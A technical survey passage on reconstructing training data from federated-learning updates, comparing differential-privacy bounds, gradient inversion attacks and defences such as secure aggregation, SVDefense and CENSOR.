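*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows the training algorithm, everything it releases, and every training record except one. A real server is unlikely to have this much information, but a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against any attacker who knows less.

The attacker's knowledge of the missing record Z takes the form of a prior π. An error function ℓ scores the reconstruction, and a threshold η sets how close it must be to count as a success. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set D₋ of known records and every attack R,

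P[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ

The choice of ℓ and η depends on what would harm the person concerned. In a photograph of a car, the sensitive part may be the number plate, in which case ℓ should ignore the background.

The baseline is the success rate of the best prior-only guess:

κ = max over z₀ of P[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η]

Balle and colleagues prove that if M satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0, no attack succeeds with probability above κ·e^ε. If the client had trained on a fixed dummy record instead of Z, the output would be independent of Z, so no attack could succeed with probability above κ. Replacing the dummy record with Z multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, including the set of outputs for which the attack succeeds.

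At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981. If the plate has four unknown digits and all 10,000 combinations are equally likely, κ is 0.01% and the attacker's chance is at most 30%. For a random nine-digit number, the attacker's chance is at most 0.0003%. If the attacker has already narrowed the record down to ten equally likely candidates, κ is 10% and the bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees no protection.

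Balle and colleagues also prove a converse. It concerns an attacker who has narrowed the client's record to two candidates and believes one is e^ε times as likely as the other. If seeing the output never lets such an attacker do better than guessing the likelier record, whatever the two records are, the procedure must satisfy ε-DP. Resisting such attackers is therefore about as demanding as DP itself, while less noise can be enough against attackers with vaguer knowledge.

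### Tighter bounds from the noise itself

Gaussian noise never satisfies DP with δ = 0. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit for (ε, δ)-DP is κ·e^ε + δ. This limit describes the noise using only ε and δ, even though the whole noise distribution is known.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, use the distribution directly. They consider every set of outputs that has probability at most κ when the target record is absent, and ask how probable such a set can become when the record is present. The largest such probability is their bound on the attacker's success. For a single Gaussian release, Kaissis and colleagues give it in closed form:

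γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + C/σ)

Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula contains C rather than 2C because it compares outputs with and without the target record. The table applies both limits to one upload with C = 1 and σ = 1.2, for which ε is 8 and δ is 0.00001.

| Equally likely candidates | Prior-only guess | Limit from ε and δ | Limit from the Gaussian noise |
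|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.0013% | 0.000012% |

The two limits differ so much because e^ε describes the most revealing outputs, which Gaussian noise seldom produces. But the protection weakens with repeated uploads. After T such uploads, C/σ becomes √T·C/σ, and after 100 the limit is about 99%, even with a billion candidates.

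Hayes and colleagues tested how close an attack can come to the bound. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker all the noisy gradients, every other training record and a list of ten candidate images. The attacker subtracted the known records' gradients from each release and picked the candidate whose clipped gradient best aligned with the remainder. The attack's success rate nearly matched the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. When every training step uses every record, the closed formula gives bounds of about 16%, 76% and 100% for these values. The earlier bound of Balle and colleagues, based on a variant called Rényi DP, was useless in this test at ε = 10 and above.

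At ε = 10, the classifier reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 93.9% without differential privacy. That ε is usually considered reasonable, but an attacker choosing from ten candidate images could identify the right one about three times in four.

Two training runs with the same ε can also carry different risks. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 over 100 steps and varied the share of records in each batch. With 1% of the records per step, the limit on an attacker's success at picking the right record from ten candidates was about 20%, and the attack reached 15%. With 99%, the limit was 35% and the attack reached 32%. Kaissis and colleagues explain that a single pair of ε and δ fixes only one point on the curve relating an attacker's false alarms to missed detections. Reconstruction from ten candidates depends on a different point, where the two runs can differ.

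### Common records and rare ones

κ depends on the record that is easiest to guess, so it may be a poor measure of how hard the others are to guess. Suppose one person in twenty uses the password 123456789 and everyone else has a random nine-digit number. Then κ is 5%, and at ε = 8 the limit κ·e^ε is far above 100%. An attack that recovered every rare password exactly would not contradict the theorem, even though a guess at one of them from the prior alone has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

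Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, raise this objection, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues, and replace κ with the prior probability p of the particular guess that the attacker makes. Under ε-DP with δ = 0, the probability that the guess is right is at most

β = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

By Bayes' rule, the output can multiply the odds that the guess is right by at most e^ε. For the four-digit plate, odds of 1 to 9,999 become at most 2,981 to 9,999, so the limit falls from 30% to 23%. The limit is about 0.0003% for the rare password and 99.4% for the common one. It holds for every individual output, while the earlier limit averages over outputs. Gaussian noise adds a term for δ, because a few outputs can reveal more.

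Swanberg and colleagues measure the danger by how much the output could raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. They express this advantage as a share of the gap between the chance from prior knowledge alone and certainty. For the most guessable secret of each type, they calculated the ε that keeps the advantage at or below 5%. An ε of 17.8 is enough for random nine-digit numbers, but it has to be 2.37 for names in a collection of company emails, where the surrounding text helps the attacker, and 0.25 for numerical passwords, some of which are very popular. Researchers who choose ε by planting random secrets in the training data could therefore leave common secrets exposed.

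The formula gives only a weak guarantee for attributes with few possible values. In a test on census data at ε = 1, Swanberg and colleagues tried to recover the sex of 100 people from noisy statistics. Guessing from the prior alone got 56% right and the attack got 65%, while the theoretical limit was 84%. GGL recovered gender, hair colour and skin colour from defended face gradients, and these attributes also have few possible values. For an attribute with two equally likely values, the Gaussian bound for a single upload at σ = 1.2 still allows an attacker to be right up to 80% of the time.

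These bounds assume the attacker knows the other records or can treat them as fixed. Cummings and colleagues extend reconstruction robustness to datasets drawn at random from a population, which is closer to the situation of a server that has never seen its clients' data. According to Swanberg and colleagues, the extension still depends on the record that is easiest to guess.

### Error bounds that assume an unbiased attacker

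Bounding the probability of a successful reconstruction suits passwords, which an attacker either recovers or doesn't. Bounding the average error can make more sense for images, because a reconstructed face can be harmful at many levels of accuracy, even when it is blurred.

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*. For pixels between 0 and 1, one of their bounds is

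MSE ≥ 1 / (4(e^ε − 1))

where ε is the parameter of Rényi DP. At ε = 8 the smallest possible error is about 0.00008, or 41 dB, so the bound would allow an almost perfect copy. Hayes and colleagues found it very far below the errors of the attacks they ran.

At small ε, the bound is also higher than the error an attacker can achieve without using the gradient. At ε = 0.1, it puts the error at 2.4 or more, but an attacker who always returns a mid-grey picture never has an error above 0.25.

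In this form, the theorem covers only unbiased attackers. An attacker is unbiased if the reconstruction, averaged over the noise, equals the true image whatever that image is. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 and the server sees it with noise of standard deviation 2. The unbiased guess is the noisy reading, with an expected squared error of 4. Guessing 0.5 every time is biased, but its squared error is only 0.16. An attacker gains more from bias as the noise increases.

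Every strong attack on noisy gradients uses this kind of bias. Total variation, image generators and trained inverters all pull the reconstruction towards images the prior makes likely. The full theorem of Guo, Karrer and colleagues allows for bias, but applying it requires knowing how the attacker's bias varies from image to image. Bourne and Allison point out that, without that knowledge, a related bound in the same paper put the minimum error of every MNIST digit tested above 1, the level that Guo, Karrer and colleagues had marked as perfect privacy. Yet guessing mid-grey for every pixel never gives an error above 0.25.

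*From Mean to Extreme* (2024) gives further bounds on MSE, PSNR and normalised cross-correlation (a measure of similarity that ignores overall scale), and recommends reading them alongside the worst-case success probability. As the noise grows, the success probability falls towards κ, as it should, but the bound on MSE keeps growing. With enough noise, this bound too must exceed the error of an attacker who returns a grey picture.

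### Weighing the bits leaked against the uncertainty of the data

Bourne and Allison derive a bound that covers biased attackers. They assume the attacker sees the model's parameters after every noisy update and knows all the other training records and the population from which the missing record came. The attacker may use any reconstruction method. They obtain the bound by comparing how much training reveals about the record with how uncertain the record was to begin with.

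1. Let γ now stand for the mutual information between the record and the released parameters, given the other records. It measures in bits how much training reveals about the record.
2. The attacker computes the reconstruction from the release, so the reconstruction cannot contain more than γ bits about the record.
3. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a limited number of bits can describe something, gives a minimum error for any description with γ bits. The minimum depends on the entropy h of the data, a measure of their uncertainty.
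4. Dividing by the error of the prior-only guess puts the result on a scale that works for any dataset.

If a record consists of m numbers with total variance V, the result is

ρ² ≥ (m / (2πe·V)) · 2^(2(h − γ)/m)

Here ρ is the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by that of the prior-only guess. A ratio of 1 means the attacker learned nothing useful from training, and 0 allows a perfect copy. This kind of entropy is not defined for stored pixels, which take only whole-number values, so the full proof adds a little Gaussian noise to the data, in the analysis only, and then subtracts its effect. The formula above omits this correction.

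For an isotropic Gaussian source, in which all m numbers vary independently with the same variance v, the formula becomes much simpler. Then V is mv and h is (m/2)·log₂(2πe·v). Almost everything cancels, which leaves

ρ ≥ 2^(−γ/m)

For a single release of a clipped gradient with Gaussian noise, γ is at most C²/(2 ln 2·σ²). With C = 1, this bound is half a bit at σ = 1.2 and 72 bits at σ = 0.1, the noise level in many attack studies.

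How accurately an attacker can reconstruct an image from 72 bits depends on m. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they were all independent, the 72 bits would average 0.02 per value, and the ratio would be at least 2^(−72/3072), or 0.98. The squared error would be at least 97% of the prior-only level, and noise of 0.1 would be an excellent defence. If 20 independent numbers were enough to describe the image, the average would be 3.6 bits per number, and the ratio could fall to 2^(−72/20), or 0.08. The squared error could then be as low as 0.7% of the prior-only level.

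Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, and a few broad patterns account for much of the variance, so photographs fit neither case and 3,072 is far too high. Nobody knows the true entropy of a collection of photographs, so Bourne and Allison estimate it from a sample, using a method that makes the bound hold with 95% confidence.

The sample size limits what they can prove. Their estimator can assign a sample of n images at most log₂ n bits more than the added noise has, which is about 15 bits for 44,000 faces. To keep the bound useful for large images, they mix the pixel values and split the result into blocks of up to 32 numbers. They then bound the error in each block as if all the leaked bits concerned that block alone. This loosens the bound, lowering the ratio by 0.10 to 0.33 in their tests. At 72 bits, the bound they can prove for real images is zero.

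### Results on photographs

The method can also measure error with LPIPS. The table shows results for 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces, with a classifier trained to recognise gender. The two ratios are lower bounds on the average error of any attack.

| ε | Bits leaked, at most | Error ratio, pixels | Error ratio, LPIPS | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 95.7% |
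| 16 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At ε = 16, which is usually considered weak privacy, the pixel ratio is still 0.513 and the LPIPS ratio 0.588. At ε = 8, the pixel ratio is between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four datasets tested: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNette, a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs. The model at ε = 16 is only one percentage point less accurate than one trained without privacy, but this small loss is particular to CelebA, where the task is easy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 8 was 65.5%, compared with 90.5% without privacy.

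The prior-only guess on CelebA is off by about 69 grey levels out of 255, so a ratio of 0.513 allows an average error as low as 36 levels, or roughly 17 dB. The attack by Li and colleagues got hair style and head position right at 11 dB. The guarantee at ε = 16 therefore rules out close copies on average, but not recognisable faces. Even at ε = 8, the bound allows about 14.5 dB.

The numbers also hold only if the attacker does not know which batches contained the target. In the run at ε = 16, each face took part in about 100 of the 4,400 steps. If the attacker knew which 100, the limit on the leak would be about 108 bits instead of 5.1, and the provable ratio would be zero. A server that selects clients knows who took part, so the 5.1-bit limit would not apply to a client with a single photograph.

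Bourne and Allison compared the bound with an attack on a model whose gradient is the input image itself. This favors the attacker because the architecture removes no information. The attacker takes 44,000 other faces, weights each by how well it explains the noisy releases, and returns the weighted average. The table gives pixel ratios for 100 target faces. In the last column, the target has a 2% chance of entering each of 100 steps, and the noise is adjusted to keep the limit on the leak the same.

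| Noise in the single release, C = 1 | Bits leaked, at most | Proven minimum | Attack, single release | Attack, 100 sampled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

No attack beat the bound, and the sampled steps were harder to exploit because the attacker could not tell which ones included the target. In the last row, the attack can return only blends of other people's faces, and no blend comes very close to a new face, so the result is not evidence that σ = 0.1 protects the target. In the other rows, part of the gap exists because the proven bound is loose. Bourne and Allison trace another part to DP-SGD itself, which spreads the leaked bits over every direction of the gradient, including many that have little effect on the picture.

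The bound applies to the average error over the whole population, so it does not protect each record. If an attack learned nothing about 99 faces and copied the hundredth exactly, the average squared error would still be 99% of the prior-only level. In the experiment, the error fell below the bound for 9% to 40% of individual targets at leaks of up to 0.72 bits, depending on the dataset and the error measure, and for at most 3% at 8 bits. At low leakage, many of these targets are probably faces or digits close to the average, which the prior alone reconstructs well. But someone with an unusual photograph can't infer from the average how exposed that photograph is.

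The theorem also doesn't account for anything the attacker knows about the target beyond the population it came from, such as when a server already holds five portraits of the same person.

### Whether a very large ε can be enough

Several experiments suggest that reconstruction fails even at values of ε far above those that privacy researchers would accept. Balle and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from a finished model's parameters and found that DP-SGD stopped it at large values of ε. The attack that Hayes and colleagues ran without a prior used the gradients from every step and was much stronger, but it began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. In *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging*, Ziller and colleagues (2024) found that private training with very large values of ε also stopped reconstruction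 of medical images, with almost no loss of accuracy. Swanberg and colleagues identify published attacks that failed against DP-SGD at values of ε from 100 to a billion.

Reconstruction robustness offers an explanation. Suppose the attacker knows only that the record lies in an m-dimensional ball of radius 1, and counts a guess within 0.5 as a success. The chance of success from this prior knowledge alone, κ, is 2^(−m). With m = 3,072, the upper limit on the attacker's chance, κ·e^ε, stays below 100% until ε exceeds 2,129, and at ε = 1,000 the chance is still practically zero. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that when the prior is this diffuse, any ε that grows more slowly than the number of dimensions is enough to protect against reconstruction.

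The conclusion depends on m. With m = 20, the same calculation gives a κ of about one in a million, and the limit passes 100% just below ε = 14. An attacker who knows what portraits or chest X-rays look like searches a much smaller space than all possible pixel values.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters in practice. The diffusion-based attack by Schwethelm and colleagues needed a well-matched prior. The extreme case is the attack by Hayes and colleagues, which picks from a shortlist of candidates. On CIFAR-10, the attack without a prior needed an ε in the thousands, while the attack with ten candidates was already close to its 76% limit at ε = 10. These results differ because the attackers started with different amounts of knowledge.

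Relying on a very large ε therefore means assuming that the attacker's prior is poor. The client can't check this assumption, and it becomes less safe over time because a server can store the updates and attack them years later with a better image generator. Weak noise is still better than none when it barely reduces accuracy, because it stops attacks that would otherwise return near-perfect copies and forces the attacker to find a good prior. But failed attacks at ε = 1,000 are evidence only about those attacks, and a guarantee would require a bound that holds even when the attacker has a good prior.

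### Whether the guarantees underestimated the risk

At ε = 1 with δ = 0, differential privacy prevents any attack from succeeding more than 2.7 times as often as the prior-only guess. Yue and colleagues concluded from their attack that differential privacy does not imply protection against reconstruction, which is therefore wrong as a general claim. Their clear reconstructions came at a noise level where ε was probably 108. At that ε, the limit κ·e^ε is 100% for any secret with fewer than about 10⁴⁶ equally likely values. Their experiment did show that a run can be labeled "differentially private" and still expose its images. The label gives no protection when ε is very large, when the secret is easy to guess, or when the server reads the uploads before anyone adds the noise.

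An attack shows that a differential privacy guarantee underestimated the risk only if it succeeds more often than the theorem allows. Swanberg and colleagues note that researchers use this test to find faulty implementations, because an attack that beats the bound shows that the training did not satisfy the claimed ε. LTI, TIGER and Grab did not come close to testing a guarantee this way, because the noise they faced had either no finite ε or one in the millions or billions.

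Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own results. They suggest that the leakage predicted by ε may be closer to the truth than people had thought, and that earlier evaluations underestimated leakage because they relied on weak attacks. For example, Geiping and colleagues' attack failed on noisy gradients, which looked like complete protection until LTI succeeded at the same noise level. Much of the gap between the predicted and observed leakage was due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

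Their experiments had no ε to compare with the results, so they can't show how tight the predictions are, but other work can. When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker ten candidates, the attack's success rate nearly matched the bound. Swanberg and colleagues found the same for an ideal attack on Gaussian noise when all the secrets were equally likely. When some secrets were much more common than others, even the best possible attack fell short of the bound, so the theorem overstates the risk in that case.

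It is less clear how well an attacker with a realistic prior can reconstruct whole photographs. At 8 bits of leakage, the best attack on CelebA left 77% of the error an attacker would have with the prior alone, while the proof guarantees only that at least 37% remains. Some of this gap comes from waste in the block construction. A sharper proof, or an attack that can do more than average other people's faces, may narrow the rest.

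## Whether the attacks survive realistic training

Most successful attacks on images used a small network, a few pictures and a client that took a single training step. Real federated training is usually harder to attack, and even *SPEAR* describes the vulnerability of real systems as disputed.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project ended without an extension. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* to show that both overstating and understating the risk can do harm.

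### Evidence from harder settings

Wang, Hugh and Li (2023), in *More than Enough is Too Much*, traced part of the early attacks' success to the network's starting weights. The attack code drew them from −0.5 to 0.5, a much wider range than the default in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, which made the gradients more informative. The attack of Zhu and colleagues returned a very noisy CIFAR-10 image with the default weights and a hardly recognisable one with a trained network. Clients also use momentum, weight decay and changing learning rates, so the server can't recover a gradient by dividing the update by a fixed learning rate.

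Du and colleagues tested stronger attacks under more conditions and called gradient inversion constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. They measured the effect of local steps by having a client train repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images or eight CIFAR-100 images. One attack searched over pixels, and the other used an image generator. The table gives LPIPS, which is lower when the reconstruction is closer to the original image.

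| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues treat any image with an LPIPS score above 0.1 as unrecognisable, so by their standard both attacks fail from four steps onward. That threshold doesn't apply to other papers. Huang and colleagues found images recognisable at a mean LPIPS of 0.35, so the two groups probably computed the measure differently.

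Knowing the client's settings hardly helped the attacker. When the client trained on ten mini-batches in turn, the pixel search scored 0.143 if the attacker knew the batch size and could imitate the local training, and 0.145 if not. Dimitrov and colleagues had more success with imitation, but on simple handwritten characters. *NL-SME* (2025) averages the candidate images' gradients at two nearby model states and adjusts both the states and the images until the average matches the update, so the attacker doesn't need to replay the client's training.

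Larger batches also protected clients, though less evenly than the average suggests. Du and colleagues counted a CIFAR-10 image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1.

| Batch size | Images leaked, pixels | Most exposed image leaked, pixels | Images leaked, generator | Most exposed image leaked, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% | 48% | 83% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% | 5% | 55% |
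| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 9% |

They conclude that average scores are adequate because images in the same batch are reconstructed about equally well, but their figures for batches of 20 suggest otherwise. About one image in 20 leaked overall, yet the most exposed image in a batch leaked about half the time. Even with batches of 100, the generator-based attack recovered an image in about 9% of cases, which would expose many images over thousands of uploads.

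They also prove that two different batches can produce the same gradient once the batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters. For ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, that requires a batch of more than 3,600 CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem can't explain why attacks fail on batches of 100.

Gradient matching worked best early in training. Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers for 100 rounds and attacked each one throughout. With VGG-11, reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Architecture also mattered. Cutting any of the skip connections in a ResNet, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, made reconstruction much worse.

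### Modern networks with one image

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker better conditions and still found little leakage. The client took one step on one image, the attacker knew the label, and the networks didn't use dropout. They also strengthened the attack by calculating the batch's statistics from the running averages kept by batch-normalisation layers. Each new average is typically 90% the old value and 10% the value from the current batch. The server knows the old average because it sent it. If it sent a mean of 0.50 and receives 0.52, the client's batch had a mean of 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70, whereas earlier attacks would have used 0.52.

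On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, this correction raised SSIM from 0.030 to 0.054 for a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution. Both scores are very low, but Valadi and colleagues could make out the content of the images. A ResNet-18 that normalises after each convolution resisted the attack, although it has the same depth and width.

They then attacked five networks trained on ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Only Swin-T, a vision transformer, leaked recognisable structure, with an SSIM of 0.387. Adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstructions almost entirely to noise. ConvNeXt-T (0.343) and SwinV2-T (0.338) leaked faint traces of colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 leaked almost nothing. Three object detectors, which locate objects in an image, also resisted the attack when clients trained them normally.

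The ImageNet comparison rests on a single picture, chosen from five candidates because Swin-T leaked it most. Another picture might have shown a different network to be vulnerable. The SSIM scores for partial success and failure also differ by only 0.04, so telling them apart depends on visual inspection. Valadi and colleagues do not extend their reassuring conclusion to hospitals, because medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

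### What a failed search leaves open

An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the necessary information or because the attack cannot find that information. Valadi and colleagues use a probe to try to separate these causes.

1. Draw a straight path from random noise to the private image.
2. At points along the path, measure how much a small step towards the image improves the gradient match.
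3. Compare this with the best of ten random steps of the same length.

If random steps do as well as steps towards the private image, a search starting from noise has nothing to guide it. In normal training, a random step beat the step towards the image at 88% to 97% of the points tested, depending on the detector. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T passed the probe on CIFAR-10, but their reconstructions were good only when the search started close to the private image. This suggests that many images match the gradient about equally well.

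These results show that gradient matching had little signal to use. Valadi and colleagues also take them as evidence that the gradients contain too little information, but a trained inverter doesn't depend on the slope of a matching objective. One of their tests shows that even a very weak signal can be usable. For the detector YOLOv8-nano with fixed normalisation statistics, the objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the path. The attack produced a uniform image in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but a faint, visible reconstruction in 64-bit arithmetic.

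Du and colleagues give a clearer example. An attack on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, scored an LPIPS of 0.205 with the full gradient and improved to 0.088 with the gradient of just one block, which holds 2.3% of the parameters. Discarding most of the gradient cannot add information, so the search must have been what limited the full-gradient attack. Similarly, the scores below 10 dB late in training are worse than the prior-only guess, and training the attacked model made little difference to LTI.

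Neither study ran LTI or any other inverter trained on defended gradients. Valadi and colleagues tested no defences. Du and colleagues tested quantization, pruning, clipping and noise against two ordinary searches and the attack of Yue and colleagues, but describe no search that imitates the defence. Two-bit quantization stopped the ordinary searches on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping failed, as expected. Yue and colleagues' attack crossed the 0.1 threshold in three of 16 tests, twice against clipping and once against pruning.

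The setting for these tests was also less realistic than in the rest of the study. The victim had ten images and trained for one step, while the other 99 clients had 500 images each. Du and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Yue and colleagues to Yue's less practical setting, but Yue's clients held 16 photographs and trained for five epochs.

Their conclusion that simple defences are enough therefore applies only to the attacks they ran. That doesn't mean a trained inverter would succeed. LTI's image tests stopped at four images and a network with 270,000 parameters, and its reconstructions were already poor at that scale. Newer attacks haven't been tested under realistic training either. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) still tests a three-layer fully connected network and VGG-16, an older classifier, with plain gradient descent.

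### Whether the server has auxiliary data

Researchers who play down the threat also doubt that a server would have data like its clients'. Du and colleagues rank knowledge of the data distribution as a strong assumption because clients don't have to disclose it. Valadi and colleagues exclude trained image priors partly for the same reason. Luo and colleagues argue that an attacker with similar data would have little reason to attack.

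That last argument is mistaken because someone can know what a kind of data looks like without knowing a particular person's record. For example, anyone can download chest X-rays without learning whether a given patient has pneumonia. The server usually knows the task too, since it distributes the model and collects the updates. Du and colleagues concede that a server attacking a face classifier could use a public collection of faces.

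LTI worked with little matching data, but its real auxiliary images came from the same collection as the private ones. Data from a hospital with an unusual scanner, or a factory with its own sensors, might be harder to imitate, and no one has shown how much worse LTI would do there. A defence that works only if the attacker lacks similar data is unsafe for ordinary photographs, common medical scans and English text, because the client cannot control what the server collects.

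### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, and every attack on a single client needs that update. In a common version, pairs of clients agree on a random number that one adds and the other subtracts, so it cancels in the sum. Suppose client A has a gradient entry of 0.4, client B has −0.1, and they agree on 5.3. A sends 0.4 + 5.3 = 5.7 and B sends −0.1 − 5.3 = −5.4. The server learns only the total, 0.3.

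If 100 clients each take one step on ten images, an honest-but-curious server has to attack the combined gradient of 1,000 images, ten times the largest batch Du and colleagues tried and 250 times the largest that LTI attacked. For large groups of clients, the size of the combined batch is probably a better reason to doubt the practical threat than pruning or quantization.

The protection from secure aggregation depends on how many clients take part and how many are honest. With three hospitals, the sum contains only three updates. If the server controls 99 of 100 clients, it can subtract their updates and recover the remaining one. A malicious server can also send clients different models so that one client's contribution stands out. Secure aggregation adds no noise, so the sum has no differential privacy guarantee unless the clients add noise themselves. Du and colleagues note that it also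 requires extra computation and communication.

### Updates from Adam and similar optimisers

Nearly all the attacks so far assume that the client uses plain gradient descent. Many clients would instead use Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average m of each gradient entry and a running average v of its square. It moves each parameter by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε here is a tiny constant, about 10⁻⁸, unrelated to privacy. The server sees only the resulting movement.

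On the first step, after a standard correction for starting at zero, m equals the gradient entry g and v equals g². The parameter then moves by −η·g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly −η for a positive entry and +η for a negative one. A client that starts Adam from scratch and takes one step therefore sends the signs of its gradient, as in sign compression. LTI recovered most of the pixel variance of single CIFAR-10 images from such signs.

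Sami and colleagues confirmed that their attack, in which a malicious server poisons the model, still worked when the client took one Adam step. It recovered every token of 16-token texts and 78% or 79% of the tokens of 32-token texts, whether the client used plain gradient descent, Adam or the related optimiser AdaGrad.

Further steps hide more about the gradients. Adam moves a parameter equally far whether its gradient is 0.1 on two successive steps or 0.5 on both. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) points out that different sequences of gradients can produce the same final update, so the server can't reconstruct the individual steps from it. The paper's attack avoids this problem by having a malicious server alter the model so that separate neurons respond to separate examples.

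*Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* presents an attack that adjusts dummy images until they reproduce the observed optimiser update, and reads the labels from that update with a separate rule. It reports better reconstructions than existing gradient matching, whether the client uses Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp or plain gradient descent. A server could also train an inverter on Adam updates computed from auxiliary images, but it would have to match the client's settings and any optimiser state carried over from earlier rounds.

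*Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) found that models trained with Adam were the most resistant to its attacks. But those attacks reconstruct training data from a finished model's weights, so the result doesn't show that an update shared during training is safe.

### Newer defences

SVDefense, by Luo and colleagues, treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. The client keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest, which changes nearly every entry, whereas pruning leaves some intact. Clients whose examples come mostly from a few classes drop more patterns.

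SVDefense does not appear to reduce accuracy. In recognising spoken commands, it reached 79.9%, compared with 78.0% without a defence and between 51% and 54% with noise. But its server also gave more weight to clients with more balanced classes, which the undefended baseline did not do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the patterns.

Luo and colleagues also trained LTI on gradients defended by their own method, which most designers of defences do not do. The table gives MSE on CIFAR-10, where the prior-only guess has an MSE of about 0.063. The last column is the share of the pixel variance that LTI recovered.

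| Defence | Ordinary search | LTI | Recovered by LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.055 | 0.029 | 54% |
| Outpost | 0.018 | 0.022 | 65% |
| pFGD | 0.058 | 0.020 | 69% |
| SVDefense | 0.062 | 0.047 | 26% |

Outpost is Wang and colleagues' defence, which adds noise according to how widely each layer's weights are spread. pFGD removes low-frequency patterns from the gradient. Against the ordinary search, pFGD looked almost as good as SVDefense, but against LTI it was the weakest of the four. (The noise had a scale of 0.03 in the search column and 0.1 in the LTI column, so its two scores are not directly comparable.)

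SVDefense was the most effective defense, though the test may overstate its effectiveness. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who generates training gradients from a substitute model, whereas a real server has the client's actual starting parameters. Chen and Liu found that an inverter loses accuracy when the model it trained on differs from the one it attacks.

The design also has two weaknesses. First, for a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is just one pattern, the error signals multiplied by the layer's input, so dropping weaker patterns removes nothing and the server still gets the features that enter the final layer. Second, the client sends the patterns it kept, so the server can project each candidate's gradient onto them before comparing it with the client's. The true image would then match exactly, as it does when an attacker copies a pruning mask. Luo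 and colleagues report testing the design against an ordinary search, Yue and colleagues' attack and LTI, but not against an attack that uses this projection.

SVDefense is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. The server has to rebuild each client's gradient from its factors, and adding two clients' factors does not give the factors of the summed gradient.

CENSOR, from 2025, replaces the gradient with one drawn at right angles to it. Luo and colleagues ran it for only the first five epochs, as its designers recommend, and their attack on MNIST improved from 8.2 to 16.4 dB once it switched off. Leaving the defence on throughout lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points on four tasks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* notes that a step at right angles to the gradient can never reduce a convex loss, which is a reason to expect training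 to suffer. The paper also reports an error in CENSOR's code that left the defended gradient partly aligned with the true one, and says that training may fail once the error is corrected. Luo and colleagues did not include CENSOR in their LTI comparison.

NODE, the control framework's own defence, adds noise orthogonal to the true gradient without removing the gradient itself. At the recommended setting, the noise is about ten times as large as the gradient in norm.

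| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | SSIM of the strongest attack on undefended gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| 90% pruning | 89.7% | 0.85 |
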